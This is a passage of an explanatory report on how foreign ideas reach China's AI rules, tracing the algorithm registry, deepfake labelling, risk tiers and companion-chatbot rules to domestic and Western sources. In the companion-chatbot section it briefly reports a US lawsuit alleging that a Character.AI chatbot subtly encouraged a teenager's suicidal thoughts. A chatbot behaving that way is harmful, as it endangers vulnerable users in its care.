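# How AI governance ideas travel between China and the West

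## How China writes AI rules and where foreign ideas enter

AI governance is the set of laws, regulations, technical standards and company commitments through which societies try to steer artificial intelligence. China has written binding national rules for particular uses of AI since 2021. Researchers who follow those rules often say that Chinese scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies study foreign debates about AI and adapt ideas from them, and that some of those ideas reach the regulators. This is a finding that readers can check against documents and interviews. The researchers often add that Western policymakers could learn from the Chinese rules. That is mostly advice, and it might be good advice even if no Western legislator had ever used a line of Chinese regulation. Showing that one had would take separate evidence.

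Both parts draw heavily on the work of Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. He reads Mandarin and lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as a correspondent. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (July 2023), he gave an overview of the rules and a model of how officials arrive at them. He objected to foreign commentators dismissing the rules as something the Chinese Communist Party can ignore at will, or citing them as a threat to spur Western governments into action. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (February 2024), he split each of the two earliest rules into its terms, concepts and requirements and traced these to where they first appeared, a method he calls reverse engineering.

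### The main rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has drafted most of the binding AI rules. The main ones, in order:

- Recommendation algorithms (final text December 2021, in force March 2022). These rules cover the software that decides what people see in their feeds, and they give users the right to switch it off. They also created the algorithm registry, a government database in which providers must file information on certain algorithms and their own security assessments.
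- Deep synthesis (November 2022, in force January 2023). This is the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated or AI-altered content. Providers must put a watermark, a mark that identifies AI content, in the file, and add a conspicuous label where the content might mislead the public.
- Generative AI (July 2023, in force August 2023). These rules put duties on companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public in China, covering both the training data and what the systems produce.
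- Content labelling (March 2025, in force September 2025). As Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe them, these rules require visible notices on AI-generated content as well as tags in the file's metadata.
- Human-like chatbots (draft December 2025, final text 10 April 2026, in force 15 July 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction. They ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors.

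Each rule deals with one family of products. When regulators find a gap, they tend to write another rule, so duties accumulate. The provider of a companion chatbot, for example, must still comply with the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. Regulators have also kept up their pace. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a note by Chinese lawyers, lists measures on AI ethics review issued by ten departments and a CAC draft on digital virtual humans, both from about the same weeks as the final chatbot rule.

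A single national AI law has moved much more slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in June 2023 that it would prepare one, and the legislature put AI legislation into its work plans for 2025 and 2026. Scholars have written unofficial drafts, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* records no official one.

### The policy funnel

Sheehan describes the making of these rules as a funnel with four layers. The first layer is real-world events, such as a new product or a scandal, that give officials a problem to solve. The recommendation rule was a response to Toutiao, an app that used an algorithm to choose news stories and was China's most popular news app by 2016. ChatGPT prompted the generative AI rule. For the chatbot rule, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026), a report in the state-run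 China Daily, gives the CAC's stated reasons, including possible harm to minors and risks to people's health.

Party ideology and the views of Xi Jinping, the party's leader, then determine what kind of problem it is. In December 2016 the founder of ByteDance, Toutiao's owner, told a business magazine that his app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. Later that month the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, replied that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. The party worried most that it could no longer hold a person responsible for which news people saw. It could have focused instead on copyright or misleading medical advertisements, since there were real complaints about both.

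The third layer is the "world of ideas", where academics, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over what to do. Sheehan considers it the most complex layer and often the most consequential, and most of the foreign ideas he reports enter here. The last layer is the bureaucracy, made up of the CAC and the ministries that draft, negotiate and sign the rules.

Sheehan warns that proposals move back and forth between the layers of the funnel, not just in one direction. His best example is a clause in the recommendation rule that protects workers whose schedules and pay are set by an algorithm. The CAC had no obvious reason to care about delivery riders. But in September 2020 the magazine Renwu published a long investigation of how delivery apps pushed riders to run red lights, and the article went viral. The clause appeared in the draft rule of August 2021, and advisers who had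 worked on the rule told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had prompted it.

The magazine drew on Chinese sociologists of labour, who in turn cited American academics such as Nick Seaver, known for the idea of "algorithms as culture". These citations connect the clause to American research, but only indirectly, and Sheehan does not claim that the clause would read differently without that research.

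### How much comes from the top

Sheehan doubts that Xi decides AI rules himself. Many foreign observers assume he does because he has gathered so much power. State media often credit Xi with directing policy in other fields but have not done so for these rules. The rules also lack the uncompromising character of policies he is known to have pushed, such as the Zero COVID lockdowns. And many provisions can be traced to the work of particular think tanks or academics, which is stronger evidence than the silence of state media, a weak sign by itself. On this reading, Xi sets the general direction and remains the final authority. In a 2018 speech, for instance, he called for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, and left others to work out what that required.

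This finding may not apply to later rules, because Sheehan was writing in 2023 about the early ones and the leadership has paid closer attention to AI since then. Singer and Sheehan report that Xi has warned the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, of unprecedented risks from AI. They also describe tighter official oversight of DeepSeek, the company whose model put China near the technical frontier in early 2025.

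Xuechen Chen of Northeastern University London and Lu Xu of Lancaster University also reject the view that rules are handed down from above. For their peer-reviewed article *State, society, and market* (September 2025), they collected laws, guidelines, standards and company rules on the protection of minors and the control of online content, and sorted them by who took part, which norms were at work and which tools the participants used. They show that China's "anti-addiction" system began with online games in 2005 and later spread to short videos and generative AI. Tencent, the video company Kuaishou and several universities sat on the committee that drafted a 2022 guideline for children's AI apps. ByteDance set its own 40-minute daily limit for users under 14 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Chen and Xu think parents' desire for strict limits explains the system better than fear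 for the regime's survival does.

This is useful support for Sheehan, though not fully independent of him, since Chen and Xu cite his work and build on his point that Chinese regulators reuse old tools. They also relied on documents and did not interview drafters, so they could see who was on a committee but not whose wording was adopted. They acknowledge that Chinese social organisations operate under significant state control. Still, the evidence that firms and parents had their own goals and achieved some of them seems solid.

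The article contains little about foreign influence. The pressures it documents are nearly all domestic, and a process can include many Chinese participants without any of them introducing a foreign idea. Chen and Xu write that the algorithm registry has no known European or American counterpart, but Sheehan reports that one expert pointed to a New York City directory of algorithms while advising the CAC.

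### From a bureau's draft to a joint rule

A rule begins in one of the more than a dozen bureaus of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The final text does not name the lead bureau, but Sheehan infers it from the office that receives public comments. By that test, the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted the recommendation and deep synthesis rules, and the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau drafted the one on generative AI. The notice for the chatbot draft, the CAC's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), directs letters to a different office, the bureau for network management technology. The lead bureau matters because its head may have a circle of trusted experts, or may favour lawyers or engineers, and that affects whose ideas the bureau considers.

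The CAC knows a lot about controlling online content but less about the technology and law of AI, so it consults outsiders. It may consult over one hundred experts from universities, think tanks and industry on a single rule, through anything from informal chats to workshops and commissioned reports. Many only offer ideas or comments, but some draft parts of the regulation, occasionally as members of a formal expert drafting group.

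The lead bureau then circulates its text to the CAC's other bureaus, and later to ministries and agencies across the government. The CAC publishes a draft for comment, often in its name alone. It revises the text, circulates it to the ministries again and issues the final version, usually with co-signers. Sheehan cautions that not every rule follows exactly this path, but the public part of the chatbot rule's history does. The CAC published the draft alone on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. In April it issued the final rule with the state planning commission, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator.

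Agencies that co-sign a rule can influence its content. The market regulator co-signed the final version of the recommendation rule, which bans using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair competition. The CAC's draft had no such ban, and Sheehan thinks the market regulator most likely asked for it.

Public comment can matter as well, and the generative AI rule is the clearest case. The April 2023 draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", a standard that no chatbot could reliably meet. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. Singer and Sheehan find many of the experts' suggestions in the softer final version. Chen and Xu note a smaller concession, which is that the draft told providers to prevent addiction among all users, while the final rule mentions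 only minors. The CAC approved the measures at a meeting on 23 May, only six weeks after the draft came out, according to the official text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). Six other bodies also agreed to the measures, which were published in July.

### Where foreign material can enter

Most opportunities for foreign ideas to enter come before the CAC publishes a draft, through the people it consults and what those people read. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a technical think tank under the industry ministry, is especially close to the drafters. In 2019 the CAC had an industry alliance set up a committee on AI and online content, led by CAICT. The committee studied recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and held workshops with academics and platform companies. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance does more explicitly comparative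 work. In its reports, it draws lessons from how algorithms are governed abroad and uses them to make recommendations for China.

Foreign ideas also enter through individual scholars. Sheehan singles out Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, and Xue Lan and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua, as notable contributors to the debate, but he does not say that any of them drafted a particular clause. Chinese academics, and to some extent regulators, often talk with their counterparts abroad about how other countries have handled the same problems.

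State media bring foreign research to a wider audience. Sheehan found that almost every early article on deepfakes in the state press cited work from the United States. The first, in August 2018, reported on a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to detect fake videos. Another, in February 2019, cited a video explainer from Carnegie itself. Companies also bring in foreign ideas. A 2020 report from Tencent's research institute, which promoted the term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfake", devoted a substantial section to American and European bills on the subject. A company with products to protect has reasons to prefer some foreign examples over others, so its selection is not neutral.

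Sheehan reports that Chinese analysts had hoped to follow the debates on the European Union's AI Act and learn from the result, but the Act moved so slowly that they had to write their first rules without it.

Chinese scholars continue to study Western work on AI governance. In June 2026 the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, launched a journal whose first issue includes a survey by Lang Ping and Zhang Mengxi of AI governance research at Western think tanks. The same issue has an article on the AI Act under the heading "Brussels Mirage", so studying Western work closely need not mean admiring it. The centre lists policy advice among its aims and has the Shanghai government's support, which makes it a plausible channel to officials, but this doesn't show that anyone who drafts rules has used the survey.

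That last step is the hardest to see because, as Sheehan concedes, most of the drafting happens in private. The CAC does not always say who sits on its advisory groups, although some scholars advertise their part in them. Sheehan's account of the clause on delivery workers relies on advisers who were involved. For "deep synthesis", he had Tencent's report and the CAC's draft, which used the same term twenty months later. He calls the term's path from the report to the draft a mystery.

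## Tracing a rule to its sources: the algorithm registry and labels on AI content

Anyone who wants to know where a rule came from has to start with the finished text and work backwards. Sheehan describes his method for doing this only briefly, but the way he applies it amounts to eight steps that a reader could repeat with another rule:

1. Split the rule into its terms, concepts and requirements, since different parts may have different sources.
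2. Find out when each term first appeared in state media, and in what context.
3. Compare the draft with the final text, and note which agencies signed only the final version.
4. Look for an older Chinese rule or practice that does the same job.
5. Look for a foreign rule or proposal that came earlier.
6. Look for a documented route, meaning evidence that a named person, text or meeting carried the foreign idea to the drafters.
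7. Ask people who advised the drafters.
8. Compare the Chinese and foreign designs in detail.

The party uses state media to signal its priorities, so coverage there helps show when the party became interested in an idea. Sheehan treats the number of articles that mention a term as a rough measure of that interest.

An earlier foreign rule that looks similar is weak evidence of borrowing by itself. Governments regulating the same product have only a few tools, such as bans, permits, disclosure and labels, so two of them can easily choose the same one independently. So many countries, states and cities now publish AI proposals that a careful search will usually find an earlier one. Similarity is stronger evidence when the shared feature is odd, such as an unusual term or an arbitrary number, because two drafters are unlikely to invent it separately. A record of how the idea reached the drafters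 is better evidence, but it can show only that they had heard of it, and they might still have written the same rule without it.

### Where the algorithm registry came from

The registry began as one article in the rule on recommendation algorithms. It covers providers whose algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of starting a service, they must file their name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information they propose to make public.

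The wording of this article points to Chinese predecessors. English writers call the system a registry, but the Chinese term is *beian*, or filing system, and the Chinese state has long run such systems for everything from construction projects to the colour of cars. The phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation also appears in a 2018 CAC document on security assessments. Sheehan thinks the registry's self-assessment reports probably follow that document.

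State media coverage explains why the CAC wanted a rule on recommendation algorithms, but not why the rule should include a registry. The term "algorithmic recommendation" appeared in state media every couple of months between 2014 and 2016, mostly in business stories. In September 2017 the People's Daily website ran three attacks on recommendation algorithms in three days, the last of which called for better regulation.

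The registry was already in the draft that the CAC issued alone in August 2021 (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated in 2021 by DigiChina, a project at Stanford University). Three other agencies signed the final version, but the registry article hardly changed (DigiChina's 2022 translation, same title). One revision gave providers ten working days instead of five to report changes to a filing. The idea therefore did not come from the public comments, and any foreign example that prompted it must have reached the CAC before the end of August 2021.

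The draft already prohibited "improper competition", in an article on manipulated rankings and fake traffic. Sheehan is therefore mistaken in describing the ban on monopolistic and unfair competition as new in the final version, which added monopolies and gave the subject its own article. As he suggests, the market regulator probably asked for these changes, which strengthened a ban the CAC had already written.

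The algorithm registry has closer domestic precedents than car colours. The Chinese government began registering non-commercial websites early in the internet era, and the CAC set up a registry for blockchain services in 2019. Sheehan does not think these precedents made an algorithm registry inevitable, because regulators usually create a new registry only when a new rule requires one. Mobile apps, for example, had no formal registry until August 2023.

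The specific proposal for a registry also came from a Chinese scholar. In 2016 a student died after a bogus medical treatment that he had found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's main search engine. At a forum on the scandal, the legal scholar Liu Deliang called for a registry of algorithms that would include Baidu's. He argued that without one, neither regulators nor the public could know whether the company had tampered with its results for money. This is the earliest public call for such a registry that Sheehan found. In 2019 Liu went further and told the newspaper Legal Daily that companies should have to disclose their algorithms to the public.

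The possible foreign source for the algorithm registry is a directory of algorithms used by New York City's agencies. The mayor had ordered the agencies to disclose which algorithms they used in making decisions. Each entry describes an algorithm's purpose, how it works and what kinds of data went into it. One entry describes a model that assesses teachers by comparing their students' results with predictions that account for poverty, disability and earlier achievement.

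One of the experts the CAC consulted on the recommendation rule pointed to the New York directory, which was then new. Sheehan does not name the expert or say how officials reacted. In a diagram, Sheehan dates suggestions for a registry, "potentially modeled on" New York's, to 2020–2021, but notes that the lines between events need not mean that one caused another. Sheehan also talked to advisers who had worked on the rule, but does not report any of them crediting New York with the registry.

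The two designs look similar because both publish a short, non-technical account of what an algorithm does. But New York's directory covers only public agencies and helps citizens monitor their government, while China's registry covers private companies and gives citizens a little information about them and the state much more.

Sheehan calls New York a "possible" inspiration, and the evidence does not support anything stronger. Filing systems were routine in China, the CAC had recently built one, and Liu had proposed one for algorithms before the New York directory existed. If the directory had an influence, it was most likely on the public side of the registry. Sheehan notes that earlier Chinese registries did not publish descriptions of this kind, while New York did. But this feature could also have come from within China, since Liu had called for public disclosure in 2019.

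The official explanation does little to settle whether the CAC borrowed the idea. An article translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, quotes the CAC giving domestic reasons for the rule, including market order, "ideological security" and the rights of internet users. But a Chinese regulator explaining a rule to the Chinese public has little reason to credit an American city, even if it borrowed from one.

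### How filing came to work like a licence

The registry has changed a great deal since the first public filings in August 2022, which contained little that would help a regulator understand an algorithm. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the registry's user manual, which contains screenshots of the forms that companies fill in. Companies report much more on these forms than the CAC publishes, including a list of the datasets used in training and whether the input data contain biometric or identity information. At first the CAC may not have been able to do much with the answers. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials who met ByteDance understood so little of the technology that the company's staff resorted to metaphors to explain it.

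Under the rule, a provider files after its service has started, and officials must accept any filing whose materials are complete, so filing is not formally a permit. In 2023, the new rule on generative AI only required providers to meet the existing filing duties, but in practice officials began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

Not everyone agrees that this amounts to licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise tried to settle the question by reading Chinese legal commentary and interviewing several lawyers who had taken companies through the process between April and June 2024. The lawyers described two parallel filings. The original algorithm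 filing is largely a formality. The second covers chatbots and other generative services for the public. It requires the company to give officials test accounts before launch, and the company may have to adjust the model several times until the officials are satisfied.

This mostly supports Sheehan. The second filing works like a licence for the services it covers, even though the CAC does not call it one. The details are less certain, because the lawyers sometimes contradicted each other and the procedure kept changing. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so no one outside the government knows how many models the filing requirement keeps off the market. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, because it can always change the model and try again. By August 2024, 190 models had passed. A slide deck circulated by SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standards,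 gives a total of 401 by June 2025.

The tests come from a technical standard, a detailed document on how to comply with a general rule. The standards committee TC260 published a draft in October 2023. Sheehan summarises it as requiring that each training dataset contain less than 4 percent objectionable content and that over 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts be acceptable. The draft's rules on training data are slightly different in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The 4 percent limit applies to the training data as a whole. The company must draw at least 4,000 items at random from all its training data, and at least 96 percent must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. A single source may contain up to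 5 percent illegal or "unhealthy" material.

An interim version followed in early 2024, which SESEC links to the security assessment that the generative AI rule requires. The final national standard took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is a translation of it, and the numbers have survived almost intact:

| Test | Draft, October 2023 | Final standard, 2025 |
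|---|---|---|
| Illegal or unhealthy content in a single data source | at most 5% | at most 5%, in the main text |
| Training data free of listed risks, checked by hand | at least 96% | at least 96%, in an annex "for reference" |
| Model outputs free of listed risks | at least 90% | at least 90%, in the main text |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | at least 95% | at least 95%, in the annex |
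| Refusals of questions the model should answer | at most 5% | at most 5%, in the annex |

The move to an annex makes the 96 percent figure look more like a recommended way of testing than a fixed requirement. CSET also questions how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing models quickly.

A standard names its drafters, which makes it easier to trace in that respect than a CAC rule. This one lists about forty organisations, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and individuals including Zhang Linghan, one of the scholars Sheehan singles out. Its five references are all Chinese, which is only weak evidence against foreign influence because standards cite the documents users need, not everything the drafters read. But neither Sheehan nor Bit Wise reports a foreign source for the tests or for the practice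 of holding back a filing, and New York's directory has nothing like them. So even if the directory inspired the registry, the part that now gives officials power over AI companies seems to have developed from Chinese practice.

### Labels on AI content

The foreign contribution is easier to see in China's rules on AI-generated content, starting with their vocabulary. "Deepfake" entered English in late 2017 from the username of a Reddit user who had put celebrities' faces into pornographic films. The Chinese term, *shendu weizao* ("deep forgery"), is a close translation. Two countries would not come up with such an odd term independently. In December 2020, the party's Central Committee used it in a call for new legislation.

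Besides the DARPA project, early articles in Chinese state media cited other American sources, including technical research from New York University and a fake video of Barack Obama made by BuzzFeed and the director Jordan Peele. One Beijing newspaper cited the Carnegie explainer "How Should Countries Tackle Deepfakes?" These citations are good evidence that Chinese journalists and analysts took much of their early understanding of deepfakes from the United States.

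It is much weaker evidence about the duty to label. A series of events in China pushed officials to act. In February 2019 a user known as "Face Change Bro" put one actress's face on another's in a clip from a 1990s television series, and the clip went viral. Two months later a legislative subcommittee proposed amending the civil code to ban using such technology to violate a person's rights over their likeness. In August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and people began to worry about their privacy.

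The first labeling requirement came that November, in a rule on online audio and video that the CAC issued with two other agencies. It required a conspicuous label on false audio or video made with deep learning. Sheehan thinks the rule was probably a hasty response to Zao. He does not identify a foreign law or proposal behind the label, and labeling is a fairly obvious remedy for content that people might mistake for real. The DARPA project was about detecting fakes, so any influence it had is more likely to show in the work of the CAC's technical committee on AI and online content, which began collecting deepfake software in January 2020 and drafted ways to evaluate detection tools.

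Later rules built on the one from 2019. The recommendation rule required platforms to label any unlabelled synthetic content they found before letting it spread further, and this sentence was already in the draft. The deep synthesis rule of 2022 added a requirement for a watermark alongside the visible label.

Tencent's May 2020 report surveyed American and European bills. It could have brought foreign ideas about labelling to the people drafting the 2022 rule, but not to those who drafted the 2019 rule, which was already six months old. In the report, Tencent also urged governments not to rush into regulation and called "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" name for AI-generated content in general.

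Tencent almost certainly supplied the name "deep synthesis". The term had never appeared in state media before the report. Seven months later the Central Committee was still writing "deepfakes", but the CAC's draft of January 2022 had "deep synthesis" in its title. Because the term was so rare, the match is strong evidence of borrowing within China, even though nobody has documented how the term reached the drafters. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed for it directly, or that officials may have picked it up once it was in circulation.

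Tencent's new term may have helped bring many more products under regulation, although the report was meant to head off heavy regulation. Officials had been thinking mainly about face swaps, but the term also covered AI-generated text and image enhancement, and the final rule included both. Sheehan allows that the CAC may have planned a broad rule anyway.

The current labelling rules and their technical standard took effect on 1 September 2025. They combine visible notices with tags in the file's metadata, an approach with a Chinese precedent in a 2023 TC260 guideline. That year's draft safety standard directed providers to follow the guideline and listed its methods, including text notices, hidden watermarks and metadata labels. Sheehan's tracing dates from February 2024, so it does not cover the 2025 rules. The engineers who wrote the 2023 guideline may well have studied foreign work on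 watermarking, so they are probably the place to start looking for a foreign source.

### A clause with a confirmed source

The evidence is stronger for the clause protecting delivery workers, because advisers confirmed that the exposé in the Chinese magazine Renwu had prompted it. The dates also fit. In July 2021, ten months after the article and a month before the CAC's draft, the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay. Later that month, seven agencies told the platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times.

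DigiChina's translation of the draft already has a shorter version of the workers' clause, though Sheehan introduces the clause among the additions to the final version. The draft required platforms to improve their algorithms for pay and working time and to protect workers' rights, and the final text added explicit rights to pay and rest. The clause's presence in the draft fits what the advisers told Sheehan, since the outcry came well before the draft.

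The platforms' responses later appeared in the algorithm registry. The delivery company Meituan states in its public filing that its algorithm calculates four estimates of the delivery time and gives the rider the longest. Sheehan did not try to establish whether riders' work has become safer, and the anecdotal evidence he mentions suggests it is still gruelling.

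## Telling borrowing from resemblance: risk tiers, companion chatbots and frontier safety

Sheehan could identify the source of the delivery workers' clause because people who had advised on the rule talked to him. The evidence on risk tiers, companion chatbots and frontier safety is thinner, consisting mostly of published texts, their dates, and Chinese experts' public comments on foreign laws. A documented route from the foreign idea to the drafters is still the evidence to look for.

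### Risk tiers

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is the usual example of a Chinese law with a European model. It came three years after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, and the two match at points where drafters had real choices. Both cover foreign companies that offer goods or services to people within the law's territory, or that track or assess those people's behaviour. Both tie the largest fines to a company's turnover, up to 4 percent in Europe and 5 percent in China. Both restrict fully automated decisions about people. The Chinese drafters could have arrived at any one of these rules independently, but probably not all of them. Their law does leave out some GDPR provisions, such as the permission to process data for a company's own "legitimate interests".

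Webster, introducing the DigiChina forum *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, recounts that a government office asked scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute, to work on a privacy law. They finished a draft in 2005, but the project stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the 2021 privacy law. Even a draft the government asked for can leave little visible trace in the final law. This matters for risk tiers, because the evidence there comes almost entirely from scholars' drafts.

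The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, requires disclosure for some others, and leaves the rest alone. Chinese officials wrote their first AI rules before the Act was finished, so any influence of the four levels would most likely appear in China's planned general AI law.

A CASS team led by Zhou Hui published a proposal for such a law in August 2023, which DigiChina translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023). Its main device is a negative list, kept by a new National AI Office, of AI products and services that need a permit. Everything else would need only a filing. A company would need the permit before it began research on a listed product. It would have to be a Chinese legal entity with a Chinese citizen in charge, submit a security assessment, and describe its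 risk management. The office would normally decide within 45 days of accepting a complete application.

In the DigiChina forum, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which organised the translation, wrote that this approach "bears some resemblance" to the EU Act because duties depend on risk. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer, pointed out that the draft, like the Act, divides companies and people into developers, providers and users. Neither claimed that the CASS team had copied the Act, and the likeness is loose. As Dorwart noted, the draft has no list of banned applications. The Act itself lists the high-risk areas, while the draft leaves that list to the regulator. The Act also exempts research and has no general system of permits.

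Much of the CASS draft has a closer source in Chinese law. The regulator would choose which AI to list based on its importance to economic and social development and the harm that would follow if someone attacked, tampered with or illegally obtained it. Article 21 of China's 2021 Data Security Law grades data by nearly the same criteria. The draft would also require developers of foundation models, the large models that underlie many different products, to set up an independent body of mostly outside members and issue yearly social responsibility reports. Article 58 of the privacy law puts very similar duties on the largest online platforms. Negative lists were also familiar in China, which had used them for foreign investment since 2013.

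Another draft by scholars followed on 16 March 2024, days after the European Parliament had voted for the AI Act. Zhang Linghan led its seven drafters, who included Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at CAICT. Cheng told the party-owned newspaper Global Times that the Act had four levels of risk, banned some applications and counted eight areas as high-risk, whereas the draft regulated only "key AI". Cheng thought the EU had strayed from industrial practice and wanted to use the "Brussels effect", the spread of its rules to companies and governments elsewhere, to gain bargaining power.

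*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on industry than the EU Act does. It has a long chapter on promoting AI, and it would let developers train models on copyrighted work without permission or payment if they name the source and do not unreasonably harm the owner. These differences are real, although Global Times often contrasts China with the West, and drafters who want their text adopted in Beijing have a reason to call it a Chinese solution. Cheng knew the European design in detail and preferred another one, so treating citations of the EU Act in Chinese debates as signs of its influence would misread this case.

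The 2024 draft may still contain one European idea. Article 35 lets people reject a decision that significantly affects them if AI alone made it, and have it made again with human participation. China's 2021 privacy law has a similar right to refuse, and the GDPR had one earlier. The drafters may have rejected the design of the EU's AI Act while keeping a part of the GDPR that was already in Chinese law.

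Neither draft has become law. China's justice minister said in March 2026 that the government would speed up research on AI legislation that year, and another scholars' draft came out of Zhejiang University in October. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, said China would sum up its own experience of governing AI and speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin (2026), which reported the remark, added that the country still had no national AI law. Three days later the legislature's standing committee closed a session in which it voted on corruption, Antarctica and water, and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's report on the session, *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), lists no AI law.

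Chinese experts studied the European design for risk tiers and, in the clearest case, rejected it. Cheng is a documented link from the EU Act to a Chinese draft, but the draft is unofficial and does not have the Act's four risk levels. An official draft, when there is one, could still follow the European design more closely.

### Companion chatbots

An American court case contributed a good deal to the concern behind China's chatbot rule. After a Florida teenager killed himself, his mother sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, alleging that one of the chatbots had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, report that Chinese policy circles often cite the case, although no such death in China had received comparable publicity. They say this attention led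 a Chinese standards body to include "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guidance document of September 2025.

California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, and the CAC published its draft in December. The framework came out before the signing, so the signing cannot have alerted Chinese experts to the problem. But they could have known the bill's contents, which had been public since January.

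The table compares the texts and relies mainly on *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), a clause-by-clause study by Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai.

| | California, SB 243 | New York | China, December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed reminders | Every three hours, for minors, to take a break | Every three hours, that the chatbot is not human | Every two hours, to take a break |
| Talk of suicide | Referral to crisis services | Referral to crisis services | A person takes over the chat and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
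| Emotional dependence | No clause in the final law | No clause | Providers may not make it a design goal |
| Training on users' chats | No clause | No clause | Only with the user's separate consent |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher | The attorney general can sue for up to $15,000 a day | Safety assessments, yearly reviews, orders to suspend a service |

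Singer and Sheehan write that the similarities in break reminders and crisis referrals "might not be a coincidence", because Chinese policy experts follow American regulation closely and often adapt what they find useful. That is a fair reason to look for evidence of borrowing, but they do not name a person or document that brought SB 243 to the CAC's attention.

The similarity is also a little weaker than they suggest. They do not mention that California's three-hour break reminder covers only minors, while the one in the Chinese draft covered all users. It is less clear whom the reminder in the final Chinese rule covers. Latham & Watkins read the rule as requiring the reminder only when a user shows signs of dependence, but Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) describes it as applying to all users.

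Work at Fudan shows that Chinese scholars study the American laws. Xin traced the legislative history of SB 243 and found that its first version would have banned unpredictable rewards meant to keep minors chatting. Legislators dropped the clause after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify it. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits, which business and technology groups had opposed. Xin concludes that the American laws treat users as rational people who can look after themselves once they have been told what they are talking to, and she prefers the Chinese approach. *Are We Still Rational Actors?* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a longer report on the California and New York acts, makes the same argument.

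None of this can show how the CAC wrote its draft, because both sources came later. Xin's article analyses the draft, and the longer report dates from July 2026. The research may have more influence on a later revision of the rule. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, already draw on foreign experience to propose changes to the final rule, such as considering users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection.

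China's rules on gaming addiction are a strong alternative source for its draft rules on companion chatbots. The 2005 system for online games halved players' rewards after three hours and ended them after five. Minors now face strict limits on playing time, and mobile internet providers must offer a "minor mode" that parents can switch on. In 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) prohibited recommendation algorithms that lead users into addiction. A Chinese official who wanted to regulate companion chatbots could have taken time limits, reminders, parental controls and a ban on addictive design from these rules without reading any American bill. The CAC cites only Chinese laws as the basis for its draft, including the rules on protecting minors online, though a Chinese regulation would be unlikely to cite a Californian law even if it had borrowed from one.

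Gaming rules explain the provisions on suicide less well. The suicide provisions fit the American lawsuits, but almost any drafter would also think of referring a person in danger to professional help. The human takeover provision goes well beyond California's law, as did a clause banning chatbots from imitating an elderly user's relatives, which the CAC dropped from the final text.

The most suggestive resemblance appeared only in that final text. The draft covered any product that interacted emotionally with users, which could have included nearly every chatbot. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write standards for the committee TC260, proposed a way to narrow it. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions:

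- the system was actively recognising the user's emotions;
- the results affected its answers;
- it replied in a "structured empathetic style".

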